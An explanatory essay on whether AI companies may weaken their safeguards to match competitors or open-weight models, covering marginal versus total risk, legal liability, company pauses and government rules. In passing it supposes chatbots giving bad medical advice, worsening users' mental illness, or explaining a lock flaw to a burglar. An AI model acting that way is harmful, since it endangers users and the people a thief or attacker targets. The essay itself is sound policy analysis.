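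When a competitor releases an open-weight model, a company's case for relaxing its own safeguards is strongest if the people those safeguards would stop are skilled, well informed and able to do the whole task with the open model. A chatbot's refusals usually have little effect on such people and most affect beginners, who are the least likely to meet these conditions.

The argument that a rival's model is already available doesn't apply to other harms, such as giving bad medical advice or worsening a user's mental illness, because they don't involve an attacker who could switch to the rival's model. The number of these cases grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has 10 million users and causes one serious case per million. If a company with 100 million users lowers its protection to match, it adds about 100 cases to the existing 10.

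### When every developer adds little to a large total

Some critics reject the idea that a small marginal contribution can excuse a dangerous product. People don't usually accept "others are doing it too" as a defence for putting lives at risk, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They mention a partial exception in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories face strict regulation, and AI developers mostly don't.

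A hypothetical example shows how much marginal and total risk can differ. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, each has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, and the first such system determines the outcome for everyone. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2^*n*, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*).

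| Developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three can truthfully claim that the risk would fall by only 2.9 points if it alone withdrew. If all three withdrew, the risk would fall from 89 points to zero. Their individual figures add up to less than 9 points, so about 80 points of the risk aren't counted in any of them.

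Real developers use similar methods, so their successes and failures would not be independent. The gap also depends on the risks being large. If three developers each had a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be just under 3%, and one developer's withdrawal would remove about a third of it. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide when the total is small, but it misleads most when the total is alarmingly high.

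The example also gives some support for staying in the race and working on safety. If one of the three developers cut its chance of failure from 90% to 50% and was still as likely as the others to be first, the risk would fall by about 13 points, from 89.3% to about 76.1%, much more than if it left. But a developer that stayed and weakened its protections would raise the risk, so the example does not justify using a competitor clause.

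If three companies' hosted models all explain the same lock flaw, a burglar needs only one of them. Each company can argue that its own refusal is pointless because he can use the other two, but together they can stop him if all three refuse. If one of the three models is open-weight, the other two companies can't stop him by agreeing to refuse, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. The case for acting together is therefore stronger when all the competing models are hosted.

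Courts already deal with harms where no single contributor was necessary. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some places would still hold each one liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that an AI company might face similar claims, particularly if it had recognised a risk and installed safeguards before weakening them, because it would then struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and no court appears to have decided such a case about AI.

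### What restraint costs and what it prevents

The main reply to the critics is that one company's restraint may hurt the company badly and prevent very little harm. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If customers move to a less protected product within weeks, a pause changes little except who supplies them.

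Companies have nevertheless held back on their own, as OpenAI did with its September pause. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

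Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said it might lengthen. The gap roughly indicates how much less a company will do alone than it thinks all developers should do together. But Anthropic's willingness to wait at all on its own counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible.

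Pausing development is also much more expensive than keeping a safeguard. The reply about costs is mainly an argument against pausing, while a competitor clause usually concerns filters, monitoring or access rules on a model that the company sells anyway. These safeguards also have costs, such as extra computing for monitoring and lost customers when a filter refuses legitimate biologists. But a company that keeps a biology filter stays in the market and can continue its safety research, so fear of falling behind justifies lowering such a safeguard only if the safeguard itself puts the company behind. Strong protection may even bring in business. Williams and colleagues mention customers, partners and staff who prefer a company known for safety, as well as a head start on future regulation.

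Competitors can raise one another's standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the risks depend heavily on how each of them does it. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that those companies often then became more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but considers Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" and objects that the company also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI.

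Anthropic's policy includes a modest version of this upward pressure. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at no additional cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release. A company whose policy covers only less protected competitors has a stated procedure for weakening its protections in response to competitors, but none for strengthening them.

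### Public rules that compare closed models with open ones

Governments have made similar comparisons, mostly about theft and export of model weights. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats safety and security as separate commitments. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, on security, appears to let developers judge their security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks, which include misuse by ordinary users, and they consider the AI Act itself ambiguous about comparisons with competitors.

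It makes sense to treat the two differently because someone able to steal a closed model's weights can almost certainly find, download and run an open one. The conditions about awareness and easy switching therefore hold much better for weight thieves than for beginners using a chatbot. If the open model can do everything the closed one can, the thief gains nothing from the theft. The condition about combining models still matters, because a closed model may be better at one dangerous task even if its overall score is lower.

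The United States briefly had an export rule based on the same idea. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without any official deciding that they had become safer to export. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to apply.

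Such a rule gives a foreign developer some influence over domestic controls, since publishing a strong open model anywhere in the world weakens them. That may only reflect what foreign buyers can already download. Weakening the controls is harder to defend when the open model is only slightly better than the closed one on a general test, or when officials use the comparison to relax protections against people who can't run the open model.

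Common rules would reduce the pressure to match the company with the weakest safeguards, at least among developers that governments can reach. Business Today reports that OpenAI wants discussions about international standards to cover both open and closed models. For open models, a standard has to take effect before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private. For hosted models, it can also apply afterwards. If a company lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, a regulator could require it to restore them once the rival's safeguards improved.
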